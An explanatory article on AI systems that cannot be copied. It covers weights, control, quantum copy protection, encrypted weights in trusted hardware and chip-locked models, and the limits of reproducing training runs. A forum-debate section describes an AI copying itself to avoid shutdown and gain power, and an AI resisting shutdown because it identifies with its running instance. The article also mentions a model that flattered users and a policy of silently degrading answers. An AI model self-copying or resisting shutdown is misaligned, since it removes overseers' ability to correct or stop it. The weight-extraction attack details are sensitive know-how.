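# AI systems that cannot be copied: control, reproduction and dependence on a single creator

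## What does it mean for an AI system to be impossible to copy?

Most AI models are computer files, and anyone who has the file can duplicate it. AI companies do so constantly to serve many customers at once, keep old versions, and experiment on spare copies before changing the one the public uses. They could do none of this with a system that nobody could duplicate, and the loss would matter more if one person, company or government also held the only means of changing the system or switching it off. None of today's leading language models is like this, and no single author has made the full case against building such a system. Parts of the case come from research on unusual hardware, disputes over who should govern advanced AI, and forum threads in which people mostly asked instead whether an AI that could not copy itself would be safer for people.

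### What a copy has to contain

An energy supplier might have an assistant on its website that answers customers' questions about their bills and can move them to another tariff or pay a refund. The supplier rents access to the underlying AI model from an AI company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar customer-service chatbot as an example of deployment.

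A model's weights are the learned numbers that, together with the code that runs them, determine how it behaves. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Developing one model usually produces several sets of weights. The *Glossary* from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, lists weights from pre-training (the long first round of training), from intermediate checkpoints, and from fine-tuned versions, which have been trained further for a particular job. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights and the training state saved at one moment, so that developers can return to it after a crash or a bad decision.

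The training pipeline is the data, code, settings, hardware and procedures that produce the weights. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying a trained model avoids nearly all of this work and expense. Someone who has the weights and the code needs enough hardware to run the model, but doesn't need the training data or the chips used to train it.

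The supplier's assistant is more than a model, though. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that puts several models, such as GPT-5, behind a chat interface with content processing and web access. The supplier's system likewise adds written instructions, a filter and a connection to the billing database. By the middle of a working day, the assistant has also built up a running state, meaning whatever a deployed system holds beyond its weights. In this case, that would be notes on earlier conversations, a half-finished refund and the credentials for the payments system.

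How much of an AI system someone has to copy depends on what they want the copy for. The weights and code are enough to get a model that responds to a fresh question with the same probabilities, though not always in the same words, because most assistants choose their words with some randomness. Copying the whole assistant also requires the wrapping around the model, and copying the assistant that a particular customer was talking to at noon requires its running state as well. Copying the running state can cause problems, because two assistants with the same open task and the same credentials may both pay the same customer's refund.

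An AI system's running state and its weights can be held by different parties. Techdirt's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future* accepts that the cost of building models may concentrate them in a few hands, but sees the danger in bundling those models with central storage of people's contexts and memories. If memories are stored centrally, a customer could lose years of them even if the weights had been widely copied.

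### Three meanings of "non-replicable"

A system might be non-replicable because nobody can copy it, because nobody can repeat the training and get the same weights bit for bit (an exact rerun), or because nobody except its creator can make a different model that does roughly the same things (a functional rebuild). A system can easily be non-replicable in one of these senses but not the others.

Suppose a student trains a small model on public data with published code, using a machine that gives identical results every time. She loads the weights into a chip that can run them but has no way to read them out, then deletes every other file. Nobody can copy the weights from the chip, but anyone can reproduce them by following her recipe, and building a rival that works about as well is no harder.

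Meta's Llama 4 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights, so copying it is trivial. Other companies also make models that do much the same work. If Meta had lost its record of the order of the training data, nobody, including Meta, could repeat the training exactly. Most users would never notice, because they would still have the weights.

A mining company might train a modest model on forty years of its own drilling records. The company could keep backups and rerun the training, but outsiders couldn't build an equivalent without those records. If the company sold access to the model, however, a rival could try distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of the company's model.

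In the student's case, a person added the barrier to copying to an ordinary digital system. Some researchers study machines where the barrier would come from the physics of the hardware. Ororbia and Friston's *Mortal Computation* (2023) describes computation that can't be separated from the hardware it runs on, so that when the hardware fails, the knowledge, behaviour and quirks are lost too. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton explains that such a machine could run on very little power, because analog hardware can exploit the peculiarities of each individual device. But a newer device can't load what an older one has learned. It needs what was called a functional rebuild above, and has to learn by imitating the older device's outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

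Hinton concluded that digital computation is probably far better at acquiring knowledge, so he was not recommending mortal hardware. Thousands of identical digital models can each study a different dataset and then pool what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights. The usual digital training method also scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware. *Mortal Computation*, by contrast, suggests that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks) may require mortal hardware.

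### Control, and who has it

Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. This definition is reasonable, but it combines abilities that different people can hold, so it helps to split control into five abilities.

Inspecting a system means looking at its weights, internal activity and logs. Testing it means running it on inputs the tester chooses, away from real customers, and observing the results. Changing it means altering its weights or the software around them. Restricting it means limiting who can use it and what it can reach. Stopping it means halting it without causing a worse accident in the process.

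Governments already ask for some of the abilities on this list. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on states' duty to regulate AI, quotes a European Union rule that people overseeing a high-risk system should be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. It also quotes an OECD principle that people should be able to override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. These abilities can be much weaker in practice than on paper. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, a forum post, describes a huge gap between having a model's weights and understanding what goes on inside them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* warns that once an AI runs part of a power grid or the financial system, shutting it down may do enormous damage.

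The creator of a system is whoever built it and holds the knowledge or keys needed to change it. The operator is whoever runs it. In the example, the AI company is the creator of the model and the energy supplier operates the assistant, and the five abilities are divided unevenly between them. The supplier can test the assistant by sending it questions, rewrite its instructions, and perhaps fine-tune the model if the AI company sells that service. It can also decide which customers get access and take the assistant off its website. But it can't examine the weights, and it has no say in whether the AI company changes or withdraws the model.

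With an open-weight model, the supplier could download its own copy and have all five abilities over that copy, as far as its skills allowed. The creator would lose some control. Bengio and colleagues note that once weights are public, nobody can recall every existing copy, and the developer can't guarantee that users will install a fix. Copying a model therefore shifts some control from its creator to the people who hold the copies, which is a large part of why people disagree about it.

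### The argument, premise by premise

The case against an uncopyable system with a single controller runs roughly as follows.

1. Developers rely on copies to test and repair AI systems.
2. A system without copies denies them this.
3. Shutting such a system down destroys something nobody can replace.
4. If only its creator can change or stop it, everyone else depends on that creator.

If all four hold, such a system is harder to correct than an ordinary one, and everyone who relies on it depends on one party that could die, go bankrupt, make mistakes or refuse to help.

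AI researchers take for granted that after an experiment on a digital model, they can restore it to its exact original state and run another, with no interference between the two. The first two premises rest on this ability. Doctors can't do this with patients but still treat them, so repair is possible without copies. Premise 2 therefore has to mean that repair without copies is slower, riskier and more limited.

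Premise 3 holds only if shutdown erases the weights or leaves them unusable, and if nobody can recreate them by rerunning the training. Neither condition follows from a ban on copying. A digital machine can keep its weights while it is off, just as a laptop keeps its files. The premise fits Hinton's analog devices better, though even they lose their weights when the hardware fails, not when it is switched off.

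Current AI systems are a long way from being impossible to copy. In November 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, committed to preserving the weights of all models it has publicly released or deploys for significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It still has to retire models because the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in proportion to their number, according to a passage quoted in Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* records that Claude Opus 3 went through the first full retirement process on 5 January 2026. Users lost something when the model was retired, but the company could in principle bring it back.

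Commentators disagree about how much comfort to take from stored weights. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz welcomed the promise but observed that it makes the models' survival depend on one company. He wanted a commitment that someone else would take over if Anthropic disappeared. *Model weight preservation*, an essay written out of concern for digital minds, approves of the precedent but considers the case for preservation as a direct remedy weaker than it may first seem. Mowshowitz's worry is about premise 4, since the weights' survival may depend on one organisation even though they are perfectly copyable.

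As that example suggests, premise 4 doesn't follow from the other three. A company can make unlimited copies of a model, keep them all on its own servers, and be the only one able to change them. Conversely, a one-of-a-kind machine could have a shutdown switch in each of three countries. Uncopyability and sole control may well make each other worse, but anyone who blames uncopyability for the harms of sole control has to show the connection.

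Much of the current debate is about sole control of models that are easy to copy. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, discusses an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade responses when a user appeared to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to the company's assumption that the decision was its to make. *All Watched Over* (2026) attributes the problem to cost. If more intelligence takes ever larger data centres, the few who can afford them may capture all the economic value. The essay also raises the possibility that the AI itself ends up with the power, which is the fear behind most of the forum discussion of uncopyable systems.

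### The opposite question

People on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the informal debate about AI risk, have mostly treated copying as something an AI might do for itself. One participant asked for research into making advanced AI uncopyable, since an AI that could duplicate itself would find it easier to avoid shutdown, use more computing power and cooperate with its duplicates. The participant wanted a stronger barrier than withholding permission, because users would surely grant permission. Others discussed encryption and sealed hardware, and whether either is more than another way of withholding permission.

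In another thread, someone proposed allowing only one running instance of an AI that is not yet superintelligent. Someone replied that this would delay the danger a little, but only if the AI spent a significant period below the dangerous level, copying itself would have been its preferred route to power, and humanity used the delay well.

In a third exchange, about emulated human minds, a participant suggested loading each mind onto a chip and then blowing a fuse so that no outsider could write to its memory again. The mind could still learn by its own internal rules. The fuse was meant to protect the mind from tampering, but it would also prevent a well-meaning developer from making repairs.

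*Anti-Foom Anti-Doom*, a post on the same forum, discusses the worry about self-copying at greatest length. ("Foom" is slang for an AI's abrupt rise to superhuman ability.) The post describes fifty million copies of one AI, each running a hundred times faster than a person and able to trust the others completely. Its proposed remedies include training the AI to be attached to the particular machine it runs on, or to regard only the currently running instance as itself, so that a duplicate would appeal to it less. The post also suggests storing the weights in write-once memory so that the AI can't rewrite itself. Write-once memory wouldn't prevent copying on its own, since a machine has to read its weights to run them.

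The author acknowledges two drawbacks. An AI that identifies with its running instance has more reason to resist shutdown, and write-once memory costs money without giving a company an advantage over its competitors. A commenter added that an AI could get around some of the proposals by building an entirely different successor. The commenter also called write-once weights technically implausible because companies want to update their models frequently and sometimes roll an update back, as OpenAI did when a new version of its GPT-4o model turned out to flatter its users. This objection restates premise 1, although the commenter was addressing a different question.

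## Can an AI model be protected against copying?

Music publishers and software companies have spent decades trying to sell people things they can use but can't duplicate. *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* (Aaronson, 2011) traces their difficulties to a fact of classical physics: anyone who can read a piece of information can copy it as many times as they like. The same is true of an AI model's weights, because a machine has to read them to compute with them.

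In a footnote, Aaronson made an exception for software that people use by repeatedly contacting a server, because he wanted to protect programs that are under the buyer's complete physical control. Most of the leading AI models fall under this exception, including the one behind the energy supplier's assistant. Customers send questions and receive answers, while the weights stay on the AI company's machines. This is a good barrier to copying, provided that nobody steals the weights or uses distillation to make a close enough imitation.

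Keeping the model on the company's own servers also has drawbacks. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues point out in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) that the company has to pay for the computing behind every query, and that customers can't use the model offline. The company could instead give customers the weights under a licence that forbids sharing them, but people can ignore a licence, and weights that Meta had released only to approved users leaked anyway. If a carmaker or hospital needs the model on its own equipment, the company therefore needs a technical barrier or has to accept that the weights may spread.

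### Quantum copy protection

Measuring an unknown quantum state generally disturbs it, and no procedure can copy an arbitrary state. In 1970 the physicist Stephen Wiesner used this to design banknotes. Each note carries a serial number and a row of *n* photons. Each photon has one of four polarisations, and only the bank has a record of which. A forger who starts with some genuine notes and tries to produce one extra has at most a (3/4)ⁿ chance of getting them all past the bank, which is less than one in a trillion for 100 photons.

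Aaronson asked whether a quantum state that is hard to copy could serve as a program as well as a banknote. The vendor should be able to prepare the state efficiently from an ordinary description of some function *f*. The customer should be able to use the state to compute *f(x)* for any input *x*, but nobody should be able to use it to efficiently make more states that also compute *f*.

His formal definition is based on the number of correct answers. A pirate starts with *k* protected programs and hands out *k + r*. Someone then runs all of them on an input, and the scheme has security δ if the expected number of correct answers is at most *k + (1 − δ)r*. Suppose *f* answers yes or no and the pirate turns two programs into five. He can always hand out the two real ones with three fakes that guess at random, which gives 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 correct answers on average. No scheme can prevent that,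 so the best possible δ here is one half, which means pirates can do no better than adding fakes that guess at random.

Some functions cannot be protected. If a program multiplies its input by a secret number, a customer who enters 1 learns the number and can write a new program that does the same thing. The same problem affects any learnable function, meaning one that someone can efficiently reconstruct from its inputs and outputs. A pirate can run the protected program on many inputs, use the answers to write an ordinary program that computes the same function, and copy that program without limit. The quantum state doesn't prevent this, because the pirate only uses the protected program as any customer would.

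Aaronson proved that this also holds for approximate learning. If someone can learn *f* with error δ, no scheme can protect it with security noticeably better than δ. For example, if distillation produced a student model that agreed with the original on 95% of the yes-or-no questions customers ask, copy protection could not push the accuracy of pirated versions much below 95%. Nobody knows how much of a large language model's behaviour is learnable in this formal sense.

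Aaronson proved that, in a world with a quantum oracle, a vendor can copy-protect any family of efficiently computable functions that isn't learnable, at least against pirates who try to more than double the number of programs. The oracle is a box that carries out certain quantum operations on request and that nobody can open. So learnability is the only obstacle if everyone has to treat programs as sealed boxes. Real programs aren't sealed boxes, and Aaronson had no general method for making them so. He did propose explicit schemes for functions that recognise a single secret password, but couldn't derive their security from any standard assumption.

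Aaronson, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection*, got the same kind of result with an oracle that does only ordinary computation. The customer receives a quantum token and access to two boxes. One box returns a random mask for the input, and the other returns the true answer combined with that mask, so the customer needs both outputs to recover the answer. The first box requires a signature on the bit 0, and the second requires a signature on the bit 1. The token can produce either signature, but reading one out destroys the ability to make the other. An honest customer feeds the signatures to the boxes in quantum form, reads only the result, and restores the token for the next use. Two pirates who split the token between them can't get the two signatures that each would need.

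Ananth and La Placa (2020), in *Secure Software Leasing*, showed that replacing the sealed boxes with scrambled code can't protect every unlearnable function from copying. They assumed that a problem called learning with errors is hard even for quantum computers, and that a suitable method exists for computing on encrypted quantum data. Under these assumptions, they constructed functions that nobody can efficiently reconstruct by choosing inputs and observing the outputs. However, anyone who holds a working program for such a function, in any quantum form, can efficiently turn it into an ordinary circuit, which is easy to copy. This doesn't contradict the oracle theorems, which assume that the pirate can't see the code.

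*A Note on Copy-Protection from Random Oracles* (2022) extends the impossibility result to programs that are only approximately correct, so allowing occasional mistakes doesn't avoid the problem. This matters for AI because a protected chatbot wouldn't need to match the original perfectly. Aaronson and colleagues call the functions that can't be protected contrived, which seems fair, and nobody has shown that a language model resembles them. The result rules out a universal method of copy protection but leaves open whether a particular AI model can be protected.

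Researchers have since protected some useful things from copying without oracles. *Unclonable Cryptography with Unbounded Collusions and Impossibility of Hyperefficient Shadow Tomography* (Çakan and Goyal, 2023) shows how to protect decryption keys, signing keys and pseudorandom functions, under strong cryptographic assumptions. Its schemes also stay secure when customers pool their copies. With several earlier schemes, two customers could do this to produce an ordinary program and post it online, which would have made a mass-market product unworkable. For unlearnable functions in general, though, Çakan and Goyal still needed an oracle. The scheme in *More is Less* (2026) also needs one, and the paper offers a version without an oracle only as a heuristic.

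These results are still very far from protecting a working AI model. A protected key is a short secret with one narrow use. Protecting a model with the token scheme would require scrambling the entire model so thoroughly that nobody could learn anything useful from its code, and customers would need a quantum computer that could do all of the model's arithmetic without disturbing the token. The token would also be hard to store, since laboratories could preserve quantum states for only seconds or at most minutes when Aaronson wrote his paper. Hardware has improved since then, but nobody has a quantum computer that could run even a small language model.

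### Encrypted weights in a sealed part of the processor

Today, companies that want to protect weights on someone else's machine are more likely to use a trusted execution environment. This is a part of a processor whose memory can't be accessed by the computer's administrator or by the rest of the computer, including its operating system. Suppose the energy supplier wants to run the AI company's model in its own server room, but the AI company doesn't want the supplier to have the weights.

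The AI company first encrypts the weights and sends the encrypted file to the supplier. It keeps the decryption key on its own key server. The supplier can copy the file at this point, but the copies are useless without the key.

When the supplier starts the assistant, its processor sets up the protected area and loads the model-running software into it. The processor encrypts whatever that area writes to the memory chips, using a key that it generates and never reveals. It then computes a hash of the loaded software (a short value that changes if anyone alters the software) and signs a report containing the hash. The signing key belongs to that individual processor, and the chip manufacturer certifies that key. This procedure, called attestation, lets the AI company check remotely which software is running and on what kind of chip.

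The AI company's key server checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved software. If both checks pass, it sends the decryption key through an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area. The weights are decrypted there, and the assistant starts answering customers. The supplier never sees the key or the weights. Most models also need a graphics processor, which has to offer similar protection. In a 2024 comparison by Clifford and colleagues, NVIDIA's H100 and H200 had this protection but the older A100 did not.

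Whoever runs the key server decides who can use the model. That would normally be the AI company, though it could hand the job to a cloud provider or split the key so that two organisations must agree to release it. The chip manufacturer also has some control, because the key server relies on it to confirm which processors are genuine. If the AI company stopped releasing the key, the supplier's assistant would keep working until its next restart and then fail to load.

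The protection is weakest against the supplier, who has physical possession of the server. An attacker can put a probe on the connections between the processor and its memory. The traffic is encrypted, but some processors encrypt the same data at the same address the same way each time, which leaves patterns that can be enough to work out secret keys. In October 2025 university researchers published an attack of this kind, called TEE.fail, on current Intel and AMD server processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. In some cases they recovered the keys that sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key can forge a report, and an AI company that trusts the forged report will send the decryption key to an unprotected machine.

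An attacker can also measure power use or timing, or disturb the voltage to make the processor skip a check. The approved software might have a bug that lets someone extract the weights. Even then, the hash would match and the attestation would be valid. The method does stop a curious administrator or a thief who gets only the disk. A determined owner of the machine is much harder to stop, and one successful extraction is enough because the extracted weights are an ordinary file that can be copied.

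### Locking a model to its hardware

Clifford and colleagues looked for a cheaper method that needs neither key management nor special security hardware. They assume that an attacker already has the model file and wants to run it on a machine the developer hasn't authorised. Their locks are meant to make this inconvenient or impossible. The design doesn't cover attackers who have physical access to an authorised machine.

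A soft lock lets the model run on other machines, but slowly or badly. One version exploits pruning, which means setting many of a model's weights to zero so that it runs faster on chips with circuits for skipping zeros. The researchers fine-tuned models to work well at one level of pruning, *p₁*, and badly at another, *p₂*, by minimising

L(*p₁*) + λ(ε − L(*p₂*))²

Here L is the usual measure of a model's error, ε is a large error that the developer chooses as a target, and λ sets how much the sabotage counts relative to normal performance. A small ten-category image classifier still labelled 93% of images correctly in its permitted form, but only 10%, the rate expected from random guessing, after the researchers pruned half of its weights.

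Other soft locks turned out weaker. When the researchers tried to make a model work in one 8-bit number format and fail in another, they damaged it in both. An attacker with training data could recover most of the accuracy of some locked models in about five passes through the data. For some models, adding random noise to the weights undid much of the lock. An attacker can also imitate the authorised hardware in software, which roughly doubled the time a language model with 2.7 billion weights needed to process a prompt. That delay might bother a business, but probably not someone who has obtained an expensive model for free.

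A hard lock makes the model useless on unauthorised machines. The developer takes a fingerprint of the authorised hardware and uses it as a key to scramble the weights. Each time the authorised machine loads the model, it takes its own fingerprint and uses it to unscramble the weights in memory. In tests on another small image classifier, accuracy was 95.4% with the right fingerprint and 10% with a wrong one.

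The simplest way to fingerprint a graphics processor is to run a short program that makes it add numbers repeatedly and counts how many clock cycles this takes. The count is a five-digit hexadecimal number, such as 4b059 for an NVIDIA A100. Cards built around the same chip can share a fingerprint, as the RTX 3090 and RTX A6000 do, so this method ties an AI model to a family of cards but not to a single machine.

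Five hexadecimal digits are 20 bits, and 20 bits allow at most 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 values. An attacker can simply try them all. Clifford and colleagues measured how much processor time one guess takes on their small model with three ways of scrambling the weights, and multiplying by the number of values gives the worst case:

| How the developer scrambles the weights | Time per guess | Time for all 1,048,576 guesses |
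|---|---|---|
| Standard encryption (AES) | 0.3 seconds | 3.6 days |
| AES, with the weights first converted to look like random data | 1.3 seconds | 15.8 days |
| Shuffling the weights into a different order | 2.7 seconds | 32.8 days |

With a hundred processors, the slowest of these searches takes about eight hours. Plain AES is the quickest to break because a wrong guess produces numbers that look nothing like weights, so the attacker can reject it immediately. With the other two methods, the output always looks plausible, and the attacker has to run the model to check whether it works. This would take more computation with a larger model, but the attacker doesn't have to start the search at 00000. Graphics cards come in a limited number of models, the researchers published fingerprints for several, and anyone who can rent the right card can run the same short program on it.

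A physically unclonable function gives a much stronger fingerprint, which the developer can use to tie a model to a single device. It uses accidental differences between chips that even the manufacturer can't reproduce. When a certain type of memory cell powers up, it settles at 0 or 1 depending on tiny manufacturing imbalances. The pattern across many cells is nearly the same each time for one chip and different for another. Clifford and colleagues estimate that about 5% of readings are wrong, so the pattern needs error correction before it can act as a key. The method yields more than 256 bits, and trying 2²⁵⁶ values at 0.3 seconds each would take around 10⁶⁹ years, so nobody will find the key by guessing.

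Both kinds of lock have small overheads, and neither takes up extra storage. Making a soft lock takes about as much computation as fine-tuning, and the locked model then runs on its intended hardware with no added overhead. A hard lock adds between 0.3 and 2.7 seconds of processor time when the small test model loads, and nothing while it runs. That time should grow in proportion to the number of weights. The test model has more than ten million, so a model with 8 billion might need roughly four minutes to half an hour with the same unoptimised code.

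Hardware locks can also shut out legitimate users. Clifford and colleagues warn that ageing chips, minor hardware revisions and driver updates could cause problems. They suggest, for instance, locking a diagnostic model to one MRI scanner. If the scanner's chip failed, the hospital would lose its copy of the model and have to ask the developer for a new one.

The researchers state that none of their mechanisms provides security on its own, and that a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and the right access could get around them. They intend the locks to supplement encryption and trusted execution environments. An authorised machine also must unscramble the weights before using them, so someone who can read its memory at that moment gets an unlocked model.

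### Weights built into a chip

The Canadian company Taalas, which presented its first product, the HC1, in February 2026, builds a model's weights into the chip itself. In the company's announcement, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic describes a chip with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B wired into it and claims that it generates about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) per second for each user. The purpose is speed and low cost, not copy protection, which would be pointless here because anyone can download Llama's weights.

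The HC1's weights are fixed in the chip, so it can't run any other model, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. Customers can adjust its behaviour with adapters, small sets of extra weights that work alongside the fixed ones, but replacing the model means making a new chip. Bajic says Taalas can turn a model it has never seen into hardware in two months. The first chip also stores its weights at very low precision, mostly to save space, and he acknowledges that this makes the answers somewhat worse.

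A customer who owns one of these chips has no file to duplicate. If the weights were secret, a well-equipped laboratory might still recover them by removing the chip's layers and photographing the circuits, as people have done with older and much simpler memory chips. The laboratory would have to read at least 24 billion bits, because the chip holds 8 billion weights of three bits or more each.

The manufacturer can still copy the model easily. Factories make chips by projecting patterns onto silicon through a set of masks, and the same masks can produce thousands of identical chips. Taalas also needed the weights as ordinary data to design the masks. As long as someone keeps the design files, they can order more copies. This ability can also pass to a new owner. *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), a Russian news report, says that the chipmaker AMD has completed its purchase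 of Taalas for up to $2.9 billion.

### Learning that stays in one device

Hinton's "mortal computation" would have no design file to go back to. An analog chip can multiply by passing a current through a component. The voltage represents the input, the component's conductance represents the weight, and the current is their product. No two components are exactly alike, so a setting that gives a conductance of 2.0 on one chip might give 1.9 on the next, and a network has millions of these small discrepancies.

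If the network learns on the chip itself, the learning procedure adjusts each weight until that chip, with all its discrepancies, gives good answers. A second chip loaded with the same settings would behave differently, perhaps badly. An engineer might measure every component on both chips and correct for the differences, or retrain the second chip starting from the copied settings. Hinton's argument assumes that these fixes are impractical, which is more plausible for a large chip with complicated components than for a small, predictable one.

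Existing analog systems are small, and most aren't mortal in Hinton's sense. In 2023 IBM researchers described an analog chip with about 35 million memory cells, and spread a speech-recognition network of 45 million weights over five of these chips. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small for a language model today, has almost 180 times as many weights. The IBM team trained its network on digital computers and then wrote the weights into the chips, so it could have written them into another set. In 2022 Hinton proposed a learning procedure for analog hardware, which he tested on small problems and in digital simulation. Nobody appears to have trained a useful language model on a device whose learned settings work on no other device.

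### Who is left unable to copy

Except for mortal computation, every method here starts with a developer who has the weights in an ordinary file. A company that keeps its model on a server can copy it freely. A company that ships encrypted weights can too, since it has both the original and the key. A hardware lock restricts only the locked version, and a chip manufacturer has its design files. In normal use, these methods prevent outsiders from copying the model, with varying success, while developers can still test, back up and restore it.

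Like the other protections, quantum copy protection still lets the vendor make copies, although it sounds more absolute. In Aaronson's definition, the vendor prepares the protected program from an ordinary description of the function, and can use that description to prepare another at any time.

Developers would lose the ability to copy a model only if they also destroyed their originals. Clifford and colleagues note that once a locked model exists, nobody needs the unlocked one. If a developer locked the weights to one device with a physically unclonable function and deleted every other copy, the digital model would depend on a single machine. Deleting the last decryption key for an encrypted model would leave nobody able to load it again. But outsiders would have to trust that the deletion was complete, because a company can't prove that it has no forgotten backup.

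If a model ran on mortal hardware, even its developers would be unable to copy it from the start, and nobody would have to delete anything. A digital model can be copied unless somebody decides to prevent it and carries that decision out, and even then the developers might be able to recover the weights by repeating the training.

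## Could the developers train the same model again?

Suppose the AI company behind the energy supplier's assistant loses every copy of the model's weights because a faulty script wipes its servers and backups. The company still has its staff, chips and training data, so it could train another model. To get the old one back, it would need to repeat the original training exactly, which is only possible if it recorded the necessary details the first time.

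### What the company needs to have kept

Programmers call a build reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets the same program, down to the last bit. The Debian project, which makes a free operating system, has put a lot of work into this so that users can check that nobody tampered with a program after its source code was published. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) wants to extend the practice to AI and lists seven things that together determine how a model behaves. One is the weights, which the company has lost. The other six are the training code, the data, the settings, the random numbers drawn during training, the underlying software and the hardware.

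The company needs the order of the data as well as the data itself. Each training step adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors on one batch of text. The next step starts from the adjusted weights, so the same documents in a different order lead to different weights. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-1B* that with ordinary data-loading software, the order depends on how many chips share the work. If the company trained on 10,000 chips and has 8,000 left, the same code may feed in the same data in a different order.

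Training also uses random numbers, for instance to set the model's initial weights. A computer generates them from a number called a seed, and the same seed normally gives the same sequence. But the same seed can give different sequences on different kinds of chip, and on NVIDIA's chips the numbers can also depend on how the software divides up the work.

The developers would also need the old software. PyTorch, a widely used program library for training models, has a deterministic mode, but *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) notes that its guarantee covers only one release on one platform. Sometimes the driver, the program that operates the graphics chip, translates the code into its final chip instructions. A driver update can then change the last bits of a result even if the training code is unchanged.

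The data produced in training after pre-training may be the hardest to preserve. Developers often have the model answer questions, get people or other models to score the answers, and then train it to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. Sometimes the model also uses tools, for example by running a program and continuing from the result. The company can't recover all of this data by repeating the process, because people change their minds, websites change, and a model with slightly different weights would write different answers.

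The Chinese company DeepSeek logs much of this material for its V4 models, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its software records each token that a model generates during this stage, and a separate log contains every command run in the test environments and its result. The logs let DeepSeek resume interrupted work without rerunning commands, and the second log also lets it replay past sessions. With records like these, the company in the example could feed the old answers back into training.

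Even complete records might not be enough to reproduce a model exactly. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework has a top tier for developers who release all 17 components of a model's development, including the raw data and intermediate checkpoints. Hatta notes that someone who rebuilt the model from all 17 still might not get identical weights, and the remaining obstacle is the way computers add numbers.

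### Why the same recipe can give different weights

A computer stores most of the numbers in a neural network with a limited number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. If it keeps three significant digits, then

(1000 − 1000) + 0.001 = 0.001

but

1000 + (−1000 + 0.001) = 0

In the second line, the bracket should come to −999.999. The nearest number with three significant digits is −1000, so the 0.001 disappears. Real chips work in binary and usually keep more digits, but bfloat16, a common format in AI, has only two to three decimal digits of precision.

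This matters because chips don't always add numbers in the same order. A graphics processor (GPU) is fast because it does thousands of calculations at once, so it splits a long sum into parts and then combines them. Suppose it has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4, which make 1012, again with three significant digits. From left to right, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which rounds to 1000, and the same happens with the other two 4s, so the total is 1000. If one part of the chip adds 1000 and 4 while another adds 4 and 4, the last step is 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010.

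The software chooses how to split a sum mainly for speed. The fastest split depends on the chip's design and the size of the calculation, so a new type of GPU can change the order of the additions. The order can also differ between two runs on the same GPU, because some programs let each part of the chip add its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. A short delay in reading from memory can then change which part finishes first.

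Chips can also produce different results even when they perform operations in the same order. To compute *a* × *b* + *c*, a chip can round once at the end, or round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default.

A difference in the last digit of one weight is tiny, but the next training step starts from that weight and uses it to calculate changes to others. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software version, seed and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on the same type of GPU gave identical results, but the weights from different types moved further apart as training went on.

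Small differences can matter even more when a model trains on its own answers, because they can change which word it picks. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had models always choose the most likely next token. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run with the same question, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so the two answers differed from that word on.

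The researchers changed only the type and number of GPUs and how many questions the model processed together. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one 7-billion-weight model's accuracy varied across setups with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers with a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. Both standard deviations fell to zero on these problems when the researchers used 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven decimal digits.

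Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reproducibility* that a model's token probabilities for a question can shift just because the GPU is processing different questions alongside it. The shifts were largest for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, where the choice of word is least certain. If developers train on the model's answers, the training text in a rerun will therefore soon differ from the original, unless they replay the old answers from a log.

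### Removing the differences

Srivastava and colleagues considered a client who pays another firm to train a model and suspects that the firm has added something harmful to the data. An auditor could repeat the training and compare the weights, but the comparison works only if honest training gives the same weights on the auditor's hardware. A company that had lost its weights could use the same method to recover them.

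The original trainer calculates in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds the results to 32 bits after each layer of the network. Most differences between GPUs are in the digits that the rounding removes. But two nearly equal results occasionally fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. With three significant digits, for example, 1004.999 rounds to 1000 and 1005.001 rounds to 1010. The trainer logs the direction of rounding whenever a result is close enough to a boundary for this to happen, and the auditor follows the log.

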